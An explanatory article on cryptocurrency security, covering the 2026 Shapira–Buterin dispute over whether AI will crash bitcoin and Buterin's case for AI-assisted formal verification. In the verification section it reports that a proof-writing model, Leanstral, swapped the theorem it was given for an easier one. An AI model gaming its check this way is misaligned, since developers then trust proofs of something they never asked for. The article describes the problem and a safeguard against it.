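# Vitalik Buterin's September 2026 argument that AI will not doom crypto security

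## What keeps a cryptocurrency secure, and where AI could attack

A cryptocurrency is digital money that people can hold and send without a bank. Many computers keep and check its blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions, with no central operator. The two best-known examples are Bitcoin, launched in January 2009, and Ethereum, launched in 2015. In September 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, disputed a forecast that artificial intelligence would undermine the security of such systems.

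### One Bitcoin payment, from wallet to block

Suppose Alice wants to pay Bob in bitcoin. Bob's wallet, a program or device that manages keys, first sets up somewhere for him to receive the money. It picks a private key, a random 256-bit number that Bob must keep secret. It then uses arithmetic on an elliptic curve to calculate a public key from the private key in a fraction of a second. Calculating the private key from the public key would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, and no published method lets an ordinary computer do that in any useful time.

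The wallet then runs the public key through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fixed-length string and is infeasible to run backwards. The result, plus a few characters that catch typing errors, is Bob's address, and he sends it to Alice. (Some types of address contain a public key instead of a hash of one, which matters if the mathematics ever fails.)

Alice's balance is the sum of earlier payments to her that she has not yet spent, all of which are recorded on the ledger, not stored as coins in her wallet. To pay Bob, her wallet writes a transaction that names one or more of those payments and assigns the money to Bob's address. It then uses Alice's private key, which never leaves the wallet, to add a digital signature. Only the holder of the private key can make this signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signature covers the amount and the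 recipient, so the check fails if somebody alters either on the way.

The wallet broadcasts the transaction to the network. Every participant runs a client, a program that enforces the network's rules. Each client that receives the transaction checks the signature and confirms that Alice has not already spent the same money.

The second check is the difficult one because Alice could sign two transactions that spend the same coins, one to Bob and one to herself, and both signatures would be valid. A bank solves this by keeping the only authoritative record of transactions. The 2008 paper *Bitcoin*, published under the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, introduced a system in which the participants agree on a single order of transactions that is expensive to rewrite.

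The expense comes from proof of work. Bitcoin's miners produce blocks by gathering recent transactions and adding the hash of the previous block and an arbitrary number. A miner hashes the whole block, then changes the number and hashes again until the result falls below a target value, which in practice means it starts with a long run of zeros. Each additional zero bit doubles the average number of attempts, but anyone can confirm a success with one hash. Clients adjust the target periodically so that a new block appears about every ten minutes. The successful miner broadcasts the block and collects new coins and fees. Other clients check every transaction and reject the block if any of them breaks the rules. Otherwise, miners move on to the next block and include the hash of this one.

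Alice's payment is now on the ledger. To change it, an attacker would have to redo the work for its block and every block after it while the other miners kept extending the original chain. Clients follow the chain with the most work, so the attacker's chain must overtake the original. Nakamoto treated this as a race in which honest miners find the next block with probability *p* and the attacker finds it with probability *q*. If *q* is smaller than *p*, the attacker's chance of ever catching up from *z* blocks behind is (*q*/*p*)^*z*, which shrinks exponentially as *z* grows.

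The full calculation also allows for blocks the attacker may have mined in secret while Bob was waiting. An attacker with 10% of the computing power succeeds about one time in five if Bob waits for one further block, and less than one time in a thousand if he waits for five. To keep the risk below one in a thousand, Bob has to wait for 24 blocks (about four hours) if the attacker has 30% of the computing power, and 340 blocks (more than two days) if the attacker has 45%. An attacker with half or more always catches up eventually.

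An attacker with a majority of the computing power still cannot take other people's money. Clients reject any block that contains an invalid transaction, however much work went into the block. The attacker can reverse their own recent payments, but cannot create coins from nothing or spend Bob's. Stealing from Bob requires his private key or a way around the signature check.

### What Ethereum does differently

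Ethereum also relies on keys, signatures and hashes, but it has had no miners since September 2022. *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a page in Ethereum's documentation, describes the system that replaced them. Anyone who wants to help produce blocks becomes a validator by depositing 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. The protocol divides time into 12-second slots. For each slot, it randomly picks one validator to propose a block and a committee of others to vote on it. The first block of every 32 slots, or about six and a half minutes, serves as a checkpoint. When validators with at least two-thirds of all deposited ether have endorsed two successive checkpoints, the earlier one becomes final. Attackers who reversed a final block would lose at least a third of all deposited ether, because the protocol destroys the deposits of validators who cast contradictory votes.

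Each validator runs three programs. The execution client re-runs the transactions in a block to check that they are valid, the consensus client keeps track of blocks and votes, and the validator client casts the vote. Separate teams write competing versions of the first two, so a bug in one version won't necessarily bring down the network.

The larger difference is the smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by its own rules. *Introduction to smart contracts*, on Ethereum's website, compares it to a vending machine, which produces the promised output for the right input without a clerk having to approve the sale. For example, a contract can hold money for a child until a certain date, or swap one currency for another using a formula to set the price.

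The same introduction describes a contract's code as unchangeable. This is true of any single contract, but developers commonly work around it by having users deal with a fixed contract that passes each request to a second one. Whoever holds an administrator's key can replace the second contract. This lets developers correct mistakes, but it also lets a thief with the key install a contract that hands over the money.

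### Why a theft usually stands

Nothing in the steps above lets Alice cancel her payment. Nakamoto wanted this, to protect sellers from buyers who pay and then reverse the charge, but it also protects thieves. If someone copies Alice's private key and spends her coins, the signature is valid and clients can't tell it from one she made herself. No operator exists to investigate her complaint. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, says in its 2025 security overview, *Trillion Dollar Security Project*, that a single mistake, stolen key or hasty approval can cause users a permanent loss.

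Companies can freeze stolen funds in some cases. A cryptocurrency exchange, which trades coins and usually holds them for its customers, can freeze stolen coins if the thief deposits them there. Several companies that issue dollar-tracking tokens on Ethereum have written their contracts so that they can block particular addresses. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could do this.

The remaining option is to change the blockchain's rules, for instance by adding one that returns the stolen funds. This takes social consensus, meaning agreement among the blockchain's users, developers and miners or validators. Bitcoin Core (2016), the project that maintains the main Bitcoin client, stated that its developers do not decide the rules, because users choose which software to run. The project leaves automatic updates out of the client so that each user decides whether to accept each change.

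Rule changes come in two forms. A soft fork only tightens the rules, making some previously valid blocks invalid. Old clients still accept the new blocks, so people can upgrade when they like. A hard fork makes some previously invalid blocks valid. Old clients reject those blocks, so everyone has to upgrade or end up on a different chain.

Timón (2015) discussed who has power over Bitcoin's rules in *BIP 99*, one of the numbered proposals through which Bitcoin developers discuss changes. Miners with a majority of the computing power can impose a soft fork. If users disagree over a hard fork, the result can be two chains, and in effect two currencies, with unpredictable prices. In an emergency there may be no time to consult the miners, in which case developers would have to pick a block number in the near future and ask everyone to switch by then. Timón suggested that developers could prepare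 some emergency forks in advance.

### Four things "AI breaks crypto" can mean

AI could help an attacker in different ways. A system good at mathematics might find a weakness in the signatures, one good at reading code might find bugs, and one that writes convincingly might persuade people to hand over their money. The damage and the remedy depend on which of these happens.

| What fails | Who would lose money | Who could repair it | Does the repair need social consensus? |
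|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematics of signatures or hashes | Potentially every holder | Cryptographers and client developers, after which holders must move their coins | Yes |
| The network's client software | Potentially every holder; in milder cases, people who trade during the fault | Client developers, once operators install the new version | Only if the rules or the ledger's history must change |
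| A smart contract, wallet or exchange | Its users | The developers or company responsible, if they kept the power to change it | No, except to take back stolen coins by changing the ledger |
| People, through deception | The person deceived, and anyone whose funds that person controls | Wallet makers and employers can make the next deception harder | No, with the same exception |

**The mathematics.** Cryptanalysis is the search for methods that break a cryptographic scheme faster than its designers intended. If it produced a fast way to derive private keys from public keys, a thief could sign for other people's coins, though not for all of them at once. Beast, Heilman and Duke (2024) designed the proposal in *BIP 360* mostly to guard against quantum computers, but also against new cryptanalysis. They note that public keys stay visible on the ledger for Bitcoin's oldest type of output, its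 newer Taproot addresses and any address reused after its owner has spent from it, so an attacker can work on those keys for years. Most other addresses show only a hash until the owner spends from them, which leaves an attacker only the time between the transaction's broadcast and its confirmation.

Beast and colleagues propose using a soft fork to introduce a new type of address that keeps the public key hidden until its owner spends. Owners would have to move their coins to it themselves. It would not stop an attacker who can work within the confirmation time, so Bitcoin may also need a new signature scheme. Changing the signature cryptography on existing transactions is more drastic and requires a hard fork, according to Learn Me Bitcoin's *hard fork*.

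A weakness in the hash function could let someone find valid blocks much faster than everyone else, and they might then gain the majority that lets an attacker reverse their own payments. Timón discussed using a hard fork to replace the proof-of-work function in a hypothetical case where one company controlled the mining hardware, and expected the miners to oppose the change. Their specialised machines can compute only the old function, so they would have reason to object.

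**The client software.** A program can contain mistakes even if the mathematics it applies is sound. A bug in a client might let somebody create coins, or crash the computers that run it. It might also make two clients disagree about whether a block is valid. The network then splits, and a person on the losing side can accept a payment that later disappears. Timón pointed out that no written description settles which client is right when they disagree, because Bitcoin's rules are in effect whatever the majority's software enforces. This complicates formal verification, because somebody has to write a specification before a computer can check a proof that the program meets it.

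If the bug only crashes computers, developers can publish a fix and operators can install it without anyone agreeing to new rules. A bug that has already put false coins on the ledger is harder to fix, because participants have to decide whether to keep the ledger's history or discard part of it, and the discarded part may include honest payments.

**Contracts, wallets and exchanges** are outside the core of the network, and a failure in one of them doesn't affect anyone else's coins. Smart contracts are unusually exposed because anyone can read their code on the blockchain, including attackers. One standard mistake is re-entrancy, in which a contract sends a withdrawal to another contract before reducing the recipient's balance. The recipient's code can then trigger the same withdrawal repeatedly while the old balance still stands. The *Trillion Dollar Security Project* also lists badly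 set permissions, faults in the contracts that move assets between blockchains, and new bugs introduced by AI coding tools.

Users can lose more than they have deposited. Many applications ask for permission to move a user's tokens, and many wallets grant it by default with no limit or expiry date, so an attacker who later takes over an application's contract can empty the accounts of people who used it long before. If the contract cannot be upgraded, its developers can only publish a corrected one and ask users to move. If a wallet flaw leaks a key, updating the wallet does not make the key secret again, so the owner has to transfer the coins to a new key. Customers of an exchange do not hold the keys, so if intruders take the exchange's coins, customers depend on what the company can afford to repay.

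**Deception** can succeed even when every program works as its developers intended. The victim types a secret into an imitation of a familiar website, or approves a transaction that does something other than what the page described. Many Ethereum wallets display a transaction as a string of code that few people can read, so users often cannot tell whether it matches the description. Approving it anyway is known as blind signing. An employee who signs for a company's wallet can be deceived in the same way and lose the money of thousands of customers with one approval. According to the *Introduction to smart contracts*, Ethereum's developers are moving to a standard called Clear Signing, under which wallets translate the transaction into plain language before the user signs.

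## The forecast, Buterin's reply and the reaction

### Shapira's forecast

On 6 September 2026 Liron Shapira, a Silicon Valley angel investor who comments on the risks of AI, forecast on X with 50% confidence that bitcoin's price would fall by at least half within two years. The news site Crowdfund Insider, which reproduced the post, put the price at the time near $80,000, shortly after a high above $82,000. The forecast therefore implied a fall to about $40,000 or lower by September 2028.

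He also said the crash would come from "AI undermining what people imagined were its security or robustness guarantees". That is broader than predicting that somebody will break Bitcoin's cryptography, because the price depends on what owners believe, and they can change their minds before anyone steals a coin. Zcash, a cryptocurrency designed for private payments, once lost 38% of its value in a single day over a flaw that had been in its software for four years, because nobody could prove that the flaw had never been exploited.

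A flaw in Bitcoin's signatures or client software could plausibly cause a crash of this size by itself. Thefts from wallets and exchanges could do so only if they also shook the confidence of people who had lost nothing.

AI could also seriously damage Bitcoin without proving Shapira right. Suppose attackers used AI to find a bad bug, the price fell by a third, and developers fixed the software within a week. The forecast would be wrong even though some of the guarantees people relied on had failed. The price forecast is a separate question from the dispute about security, and most of the rest of Buterin's reply concerns security.

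### Buterin's reply

Buterin replied on 7 September that he took the opposite side. Taken literally, this commits him to very little, because anyone who puts the chance of an AI-caused crash below 50% is on the opposite side from Shapira, even someone quite worried who puts it at 20%. Buterin gave no probability of his own for the crash, so his reasons are more informative than the side he picked.

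Buterin wrote that he was "quite optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term". He identified the main problem as the transition, when AI can already find flaws quickly but most systems have not yet been hardened. He had defended his long-term optimism before. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* quotes a post of 18 May in which he disputed the claim that AI bug-finding would make secure code impossible, citing formal verification as a major reason.

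These two points don't answer Shapira on their own, because his forecast ends in September 2028. Someone can be confident about the security of software in 2040 and still expect a terrible 2027. If the transition is the dangerous part and is happening now, the forecast covers the years in which Buterin's own view implies the most danger. To disagree with Shapira about those two years, Buterin needs a reason to think Bitcoin will get through the transition without a disaster.

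His next point supplies one. He expected Bitcoin to do well with "at least any issues that do not require social consensus". iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin desestimó que Bitcoin no corre peligro ante la IA* (2026) and Crowdfund Insider both report that his example was an attack on the network layer, the connections clients use to pass transactions and blocks to each other. For example, an attacker who controls all of one client's connections can hide new blocks from it, and its owner may then accept a payment that never reached the rest of the network. Developers can respond by publishing a client that chooses its connections more carefully.

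Buterin also mentioned changes by mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the income. A pool's operator usually assembles the blocks for all members, so a few large pools can protect most of the mining by updating their software. Neither remedy changes Bitcoin's rules, so each operator who installs the new version is better protected immediately, even if others do not install it.

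His last technical reason concerned problems that software updates cannot fix so easily. He called the chance of an actual break in Bitcoin's hash functions or proof of work "tiny" but did not give a number.

Together these points make a reasonable argument that Bitcoin can repair the likely problems quickly and that the problems it could not repair quickly are very unlikely. But some problems fall into neither group. For example, a bug that put false coins on the ledger would need social consensus to undo but would leave hashes and proof of work intact.

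Signatures may be a larger gap, because replacing Bitcoin's signature scheme would also need social consensus. Crowdfund Insider's account of the "tiny" remark mentions only hash functions and proof of work. iProUP refers more loosely to a break in cryptographic functions "such as" hashes, which might include signatures. Confidence in hash functions does not automatically extend to signatures, because the arithmetic behind signatures has a structure that an attacker can try to exploit, while a good hash function has much less.

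With the words "at least," he left open how Bitcoin would cope with a problem that did require consensus. He did not predict that it would fail, but he offered no assurance about the repairs that would take longest to agree on, some of which would follow the most damaging failures.

Finally, Buterin said that about 90% of his wealth was already a bet against Shapira's claim. Because most of that wealth is in ether, he added that he assumed Shapira would say something similar about Ethereum. According to Crowdfund Insider, the reasoning is that a fundamental cryptographic failure would not be limited to one chain. Haberler's *Yapay zeka Bitcoin'i düşürecek mi?* (2026) summarized the exchange for Turkish readers the same day, leading with the price forecast and the 90% figure.

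### The reports of mid-September

A second group of stories followed about ten days later. On 17 September, the news site CoinGape published *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* (Singh, 2026), which reported that Buterin had rejected the idea that AI hacking meant doomsday for cybersecurity and a crash in crypto. The next day, Haberler's *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt* (2026) reported that he had rejected the view that AI-assisted attacks would inevitably bring down crypto security and argued that people could use the same technology to make software safer.

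The stories of 17–18 September probably concern a later statement. Haberler had already covered the exchange with Shapira on 7 September, and its second story has a different emphasis. In that story, Buterin answers the claim that collapse is inevitable by saying that defenders can use AI too. Neither outlet mentioned the halving of bitcoin's price or the 90% figure when introducing the later story. This evidence is only circumstantial, since news sites often return to an old quotation with a new angle. If Buterin did post again, it is unclear whom he was answering.

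CoinGape added in its headline that there was "a catch". Buterin made two qualifications in his reply to Shapira that would fit this description. He noted the difficulty of the transition, and he limited his confidence to problems that need no social consensus. It is unclear whether Singh meant either of them.

The mid-September version differs from the earlier one in a way that affects the argument. "Collapse is not inevitable" is a much weaker claim than "bitcoin's price will probably not halve because of AI". Someone could accept that defenders will have good tools and still doubt that they will use them in time. The statement about inevitability supports Buterin's long-run optimism, but it does not address the two years Shapira's forecast covers.

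### What would settle the disagreement

If bitcoin trades at $35,000 in the summer of 2028, Shapira will be right about the price, but the forecast also depends on why it fell. Bitcoin has often lost half its value for reasons unrelated to AI. It fell by more than three-quarters after its peaks in 2013, 2017 and 2021. During the first of these declines, Mt. Gox, then the largest exchange, went bankrupt after losing hundreds of thousands of its customers' coins. The last coincided with rising interest rates and the failure of another large exchange, FTX.

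A similar fall had occurred only months before the forecast. Benzinga's *So, Bitcoin Down 45% Doesn't Mean It Failed?* reported that Matt Hougan, chief investment officer of the crypto asset manager Bitwise, believed a 45% drop did not show that bitcoin had failed, and that the currency was still in its "teenage" phase. Bitwise sells crypto investments, so Hougan has an interest in that reading. The drop does show that bitcoin can lose nearly half its value without anyone breaking its security. Fortune (2026) described the early February sell-off as one of the worst in memory.

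A simple model gives a rough estimate of how common such falls should be. If the logarithm of the price follows a random walk with no trend and an annual volatility of *σ*, the chance that the price falls to half its starting value at some point within *T* years is 2Φ(−ln 2 / (*σ*√*T*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 50% volatility, which is in the normal range for bitcoin in recent years, the chance over two years is about 33%. It is about 22% at 40% volatility and 41% at 60%. These figures are approximate because real prices have more extreme moves than the model allows.

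Even without any effect from AI, then, bitcoin would have about a one in three chance of falling below $40,000 at some point before September 2028. The chance that it would be below $40,000 on the final day is about 16%. Shapira did not specify in his post which he meant, and the two sides would have to agree on this for a formal bet.

A crash by itself would be weak evidence for Shapira's forecast. Shapira gives a 50% chance to a crash caused by AI. If other causes independently have a one-in-three chance of producing a crash, he should put the probability of some crash at about 67%. A sceptic who gives the AI-caused crash only 5% (an illustrative figure, because Buterin gave none) should still put the probability of some crash at about 37%. An observer who began undecided between the two estimates, and learned only that the price had halved, should move to about 65% in favour of Shapira's.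 Two years without a crash would move the observer about as far towards the sceptic's.

To learn more, people would need to agree on the cause, which could be hard even if AI were plainly involved. In June 2026 bitcoin fell 17% in a week, erasing $200 billion of market value. Acuna reported in *Bitcoin maximalists blame AI boom for crypto crash* that several prominent bitcoin supporters, including Michael Saylor and Jameson Lopp, attributed the fall to investors moving money into the AI industry. If they were right, AI caused the drop for reasons unrelated to security. Benzinga mentioned another possibility, a widely shared scenario from the firm Citrini Research in which AI's success sets off a crash in both shares and crypto. That would not support Shapira either.

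Comparing bitcoin with other assets would only partly help explain a fall in its price. If shares and bitcoin fell together, the cause would more likely be a general panic than a flaw in Bitcoin. If bitcoin fell while shares in AI companies rose, investors might be fleeing a security problem or just seeking better returns. The clearest evidence would be a steep fall within hours of somebody publishing a flaw that AI was known to have found. A slow loss of confidence over many months would be much harder to attribute, and people who had already taken opposing sides would probably interpret it differently.

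Shapira and Buterin disagreed publicly, with an approximate deadline, but no report of the exchange mentions an agreed stake, a judge or a rule for deciding the cause.

### Whether holding ether is a bet

If AI wrecks confidence in crypto, Buterin loses money, but Shapira does not receive it as the winner of a bet would. If nothing happens, Buterin keeps his ether and Shapira owes him nothing. The value of his ether also depends on many events that have no bearing on who was right, unlike the payoff of a simple even-money bet.

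| What happens by September 2028 | Is Shapira right? | Buterin's ether | Buterin's result in an even-money bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI undermines confidence in both networks and bitcoin halves | Yes | Loses heavily | Loses |
| AI exposes a weakness in Bitcoin alone and bitcoin halves | Yes | Could fall or rise | Loses |
| Bitcoin halves for some other reason | No | Probably loses heavily | Wins |
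| Bitcoin does not halve | No | Moves with the market | Wins |

The second row is a real possibility because the two networks have different weaknesses. A faster way of mining would not affect Ethereum, which has no miners, and its competing clients give it some protection against a bug in any one of them. A bad enough run of thefts from smart contracts could hurt ether without hurting bitcoin. Buterin's assumption that Shapira would say the same about Ethereum is reasonable for a failure in the mathematics both networks rely on, but for other failures, owning a fortune in ether is weak evidence of confidence in Bitcoin.

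Buterin still has a large stake in ether. According to Crowdfund Insider, he said in May that nearly 90% of his net worth was in ether, and that he had already committed the rest, held in conventional currency on a blockchain, to open-source projects. Practically all the wealth he was still free to spend was therefore in ether. If ether lost half its value, he would lose about 45% of his wealth.

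The May disclosure also shows that he did not take on this exposure in response to Shapira. As a founder who kept his coins, he would have other reasons not to sell even if he had doubts. A big sale would probably push the price down while he was selling, and would be widely read as a loss of faith in his own project. Keeping the coins is still some evidence that he rejects Shapira's 50%, since few people would knowingly accept even odds of losing close to half of what they own. Buying more ether after reading the forecast, or offering Shapira a wager on stated terms, would have been stronger evidence.

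Buterin's holdings may bias his judgment, since people tend to find reasons to think well of assets they own. He also gains if his words reassure other holders, so he would have reason to sound optimistic in public even if he privately agreed with Shapira. But he would also lose money if he were wrong, which gives him more reason than most commentators to examine the danger carefully, and he knows the technology far better than a typical investor does.

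Buterin's record makes it less likely that he was simply promoting crypto. In February, Fortune counted him among the insiders who were openly unhappy with the state of the industry, at a time when such remarks could hardly have helped the price. Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* in November that Buterin supported slowing the race to build AI data centres. In his reply to Shapira, he volunteered that the transition was a problem and limited his assurance to one class of repairs. A promoter would more likely have left both out.

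Shapira has a different stake. He is publicly known for warning about AI, and a dramatic forecast attracts attention whether or not it comes true. He gave a cause and a deadline for his 50% figure but no calculation, so readers can't see how he arrived at it or check where it might be too high. Neither man's interests determine who is right. Buterin's 90% is a reason to believe he means what he says, but his technical claims need separate support.

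### The reaction

Named people said little in public, and the press coverage includes no answer from Shapira to Buterin's reasons and no response from a Bitcoin developer, an Ethereum developer or an independent security researcher. These people could have challenged the weakest parts of the argument, such as whether "tiny" applied to signatures.

Reporters mostly treated the exchange as a dispute about cryptography. Crowdfund Insider described one camp as fearing that AI would find weaknesses in SHA-256, Bitcoin's hash function, and the other as thinking such a collapse remote. Shapira's post named no algorithm, and his phrase about imagined guarantees also covers faulty clients and lost confidence. Reporters narrowed it to broken hashes, the question on which Buterin's position is strongest. Crowdfund Insider also concluded that he was betting most of his fortune on Bitcoin's foundational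 security, which leaves out the limits he had put on his claim.

iProUP, an Argentine business site, paid more attention to what was already happening outside the core network. It listed the permanent closure of LNP2PBot, a service for trading bitcoin between individuals, a hack of Liquid, a separate network linked to Bitcoin, and vulnerabilities in Coldcard, a device for storing bitcoin keys. It also cited a count by the security firm Blockaid, in which incidents in the first half of 2026 exceeded the total for the whole of 2025 by 240%. iProUP noted that a rise in attacks on applications and services does not imply an equal weakness in Bitcoin's protocol.

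The Coldcard case helps explain why Shapira's forecast found an audience. The podcast Unchained reported that thieves had taken nearly $100 million because of a fault in how the device generated random numbers, which a one-word code change had introduced five years earlier. An AI coding tool found the fault in eight minutes. A wallet's private key is safe only if nobody can guess it, so such a fault can expose funds even when the cryptography is sound. Yet bitcoin was still trading near $80,000 when Shapira posted. One large theft from a bitcoin-only product had evidently not persuaded the market that Bitcoin itself was unsafe, though a series of such thefts might.

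The exchange also appears in a monitor of AI harms run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The monitor sorts news stories into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. *Debate Over AI-Driven Threats to Bitcoin's Security and Value* is classified as a hazard. This gives Shapira only limited support, because an AI system wrote both the summary and the reason for the classification from press coverage, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view. The entry also repeats the narrow reading, in which Shapira was warning about attacks on Bitcoin's cryptography.

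Investors could have reacted by selling bitcoin without commenting publicly. If they had previously seen no chance that AI would halve bitcoin's price, and Shapira had convinced them that the chance was 50%, the price should have fallen by about a quarter, to around $60,000. None of the September reports describes a fall like that. But a short post with no new technical evidence would be unlikely to move a market this large, and investors may already have allowed for some risk from AI. A steady price would show that the forecast had not changed many minds, but it would not show that the forecast was wrong.

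Later price movements are no easier to interpret. Francis reported on 9 November that AI tokens, cryptocurrencies tied to AI projects, had fallen 29.7% in 30 days, three times as much as bitcoin, which implies that bitcoin fell about 10%. If traders had mainly feared that AI would break Bitcoin, one might expect bitcoin to fall more than tokens that benefit from enthusiasm about AI. The pattern looks more like worry about an AI investment bubble, the possibility Francis raised, although small, volatile tokens tend to fall further than bitcoin in almost any downturn.

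## The argument that AI favours defenders: proving software correct

Buterin (2026) explained the theory behind his optimism in *A shallow dive into formal verification*, an essay published on 18 May. One person he was answering had argued that defenders must now spend more on AI to secure a system than attackers spend to break it. Others had concluded that developers should stop publishing their source code.

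The spending argument has some merit. Suppose a program has *n* bugs, an attacker and a defender search for them independently, and the defender works *r* times as fast. The defender finds any given bug first with probability *r*/(*r* + 1), and finds all of them first with probability (*r*/(*r* + 1))^*n*. With 20 bugs and a tenfold advantage in speed, the defender finds them all first only about 15% of the time. Even with a hundredfold advantage, the attacker has an 18% chance of finding at least one bug first, which may be enough to empty a contract that holds money.

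Buterin thinks this race is temporary. He agrees with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that a program's defects are finite and that defenders will be able to find them all. He also expects older methods, such as safer programming languages and better testing, to keep helping. His favourite tool is formal verification, which produces a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. A proof that a program has no bugs of a certain kind would end the race for those bugs, because there would be none for attackers to find.

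Buterin was interested in proving software correct before the current alarm about AI. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued that society should deliberately speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. The description of *Formal Verification in the Ethereum Protocol*, a 2024 panel at Ethereum's developer conference, Devcon, quotes his belief that "ethereum's biggest technical risk probably is bugs in code".

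### From a specification to a checked proof

A program's code determines what it does with any given input. A claim that the result has a certain property for every input is therefore a mathematical statement that somebody can prove or disprove, like a statement about prime numbers.

Buterin illustrates the idea with the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, ...), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Every third number seems to be even. Checking the first million numbers would not prove this, but a short argument does. The first three numbers are odd, odd and even. After any block with that pattern, the next number is odd plus even, which is odd, then even plus odd, which is also odd, then odd plus odd, which is even. The pattern therefore repeats forever, so these three additions cover the whole infinite sequence. Proofs about programs work the same way, by reasoning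 about an arbitrary input instead of trying particular ones.

In practice the work has four steps:

1. Someone writes the specification, the precise statement of what the program must do, in a language such as Lean, which serves for both programs and proofs.
2. Someone writes the program, or has an AI write it.
3. An AI tries to prove that the program meets the specification. It can work unattended for hours, running the checker on each attempt and using the error messages to improve the next one.
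4. The checker, a small program called the kernel, confirms that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

Nobody has to trust the AI in the third step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the AI has to try again. Checking a proof is routine even though finding one can be extremely hard, much as confirming a Bitcoin block takes far less work than mining it.

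The kernel must be trustworthy, so its developers keep it small. Slides from a June talk by Lean (2026) list a reference kernel in C++ and independent ones in Rust and in Lean itself. A sceptic can check the same proof with several kernels, and a false proof would pass only if every one of them had a bug that let it through.

The one way around the checker is to change the theorem being proved. Buterin reports that a small proof-writing model called Leanstral once replaced the statement he had given it with an easier one. The kernel cannot detect this because it has no record of which theorem the user wanted. Axiom, a company that used AI to verify circuits for two standard hash functions, guards against this with a tool that checks whether the theorem is still the intended one.

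A person therefore has to read the final theorem and the definitions it relies on, but can skip the proof and most of the code. This saves a lot of work when the goal is much simpler than the program. An example from Lean is zlib, a widely used compression library that an AI converted to Lean and proved correct. The main theorem is that if you compress any data up to a given size and then decompress the result, you get the original back. A reader can understand that without knowing how compression works.

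The reader still has to notice what that sentence leaves out, because it would also be true of a compression program that left the data unchanged.

### A token transfer that creates money

Consider a simplified contract that records how many tokens each person holds. To transfer *n* tokens, it does the following:

1. Read the sender's balance *a* and the recipient's balance *b*.
2. Stop if *a* is less than *n*.
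3. Set the sender's balance to *a* − *n*.
4. Set the recipient's balance to *b* + *n*.

If Alice has 100 tokens, Bob has 50 and Alice sends Bob 30, they end with 70 and 80, and the total is still 150. But if Alice sends 30 tokens to herself, the contract reads her balance twice and gets 100 both times. The third step sets her balance to 70. The fourth adds 30 to the old figure of 100 and writes 130 over the 70, which creates 30 new tokens. If she sends herself her whole balance instead, it doubles each time, so ten transfers turn 100 tokens into 102,400.

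The contract does not crash or report an error when this happens. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs, meaning behaviour that breaks the unwritten rules of how a program should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Ordinary testing might well miss it. An Ethereum address has 160 bits, so a test that picks the sender and recipient at random has about one chance in 10^48 of picking the same address for both. An experienced tester would try a self-transfer deliberately, since it is a known source of bugs, but this approach only helps with cases somebody has thought of.

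Suppose the developers state a theorem: for every set of balances and every sender, recipient and amount, the sum of all balances is the same after a transfer as before. To prove it, the AI has to consider two cases. If the sender and recipient are different people, one balance falls by *n* and the other rises by *n*, so the total does not change. If they are the same person, the final balance is *a* + *n*, so the total grows by *n*. The theorem would then hold only if *n* were zero, which it isn't in any real transfer. The proof cannot be completed, and the developers can see from the failed case that the flaw is in how the code handles transfers to oneself.

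Reading the recipient's balance after writing the sender's fixes the bug. When Alice sends 30 to herself, the contract then reads 70, adds 30 and restores her balance to 100. Both cases now work, and the checker accepts the proof.

Nobody had to think of self-transfers to find this bug, because "every sender, recipient and amount" includes them. For the same reason, the proof rules out every other bug that creates or destroys tokens in a transfer.

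The theorem about total supply does not rule out any other bug. The four steps never check who asked for the transfer. If Mallory can order the contract to move Alice's 100 tokens to him, the total does not change and the theorem is still true. The developers need to prove another theorem to rule this out, and probably more after that.

| Theorem, for every transfer | What it rules out | What could still go wrong |
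|---|---|---|
| The total supply stays the same | Creating or destroying tokens | Someone moves tokens they do not own |
| A balance falls only if its owner authorised the transfer | Taking tokens without a valid signature | The contract moves more than the owner authorised |
| If the contract accepts a transfer between two people, exactly the authorised amount moves and no other balance changes | Wrong amounts and wrong recipients | The contract refuses every transfer, so the tokens are stuck |

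All three theorems would hold while a thief spent Alice's tokens with a stolen key.

### The Ethereum projects Buterin names

Buterin thinks the method best suits programs whose purpose is much easier to describe than their code. Several parts of Ethereum's planned upgrades fit this description, including the STARK, a cryptographic certificate that a computation produced a certain result. A client can check the certificate much faster than it can repeat the computation. A bug in the checking software might let someone forge a certificate for a false result and create coins unnoticed.

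STARK software is very complicated, but Buterin can state its main security property in one sentence. If the software accepts a certificate that program *P* turns input *x* into output *y*, then either *P*(*x*) = *y* or someone has broken the hash function it relies on. The Arklib project aims to build a STARK implementation with a complete proof that it has this property. A related project, VCV-io, provides a foundation for proofs about other cryptographic protocols.

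A more ambitious project, evm-asm, is an implementation of the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), the part of a client that runs smart contracts. Its developers are writing it directly in the basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. This should make it very fast, but programmers mostly gave up writing this way decades ago because the code is so hard to read. Adding two numbers takes 30 instructions, because the EVM's numbers have 256 bits and the processor handles 64 at a time. The code has to add four pieces separately and carry between them. A mistake in one carry would give wrong answers only for certain numbers, so it would be easy to overlook.

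The specification for all 30 instructions is ordinary addition, discarding anything beyond 256 bits. The developers write a second EVM in Lean that is slow but easy to read, and aim to prove that the two always give the same results. People can then read the Lean version and run the faster one. Buterin credits the developer Yoichi Hirai with calling this approach the ultimate form of software development. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* describes sitting in a Portuguese café, approving new proofs on a phone, and making 200 to 600 changes to the code per day. No one could review that much code by eye, so the security of the result depends almost entirely on the theorems.

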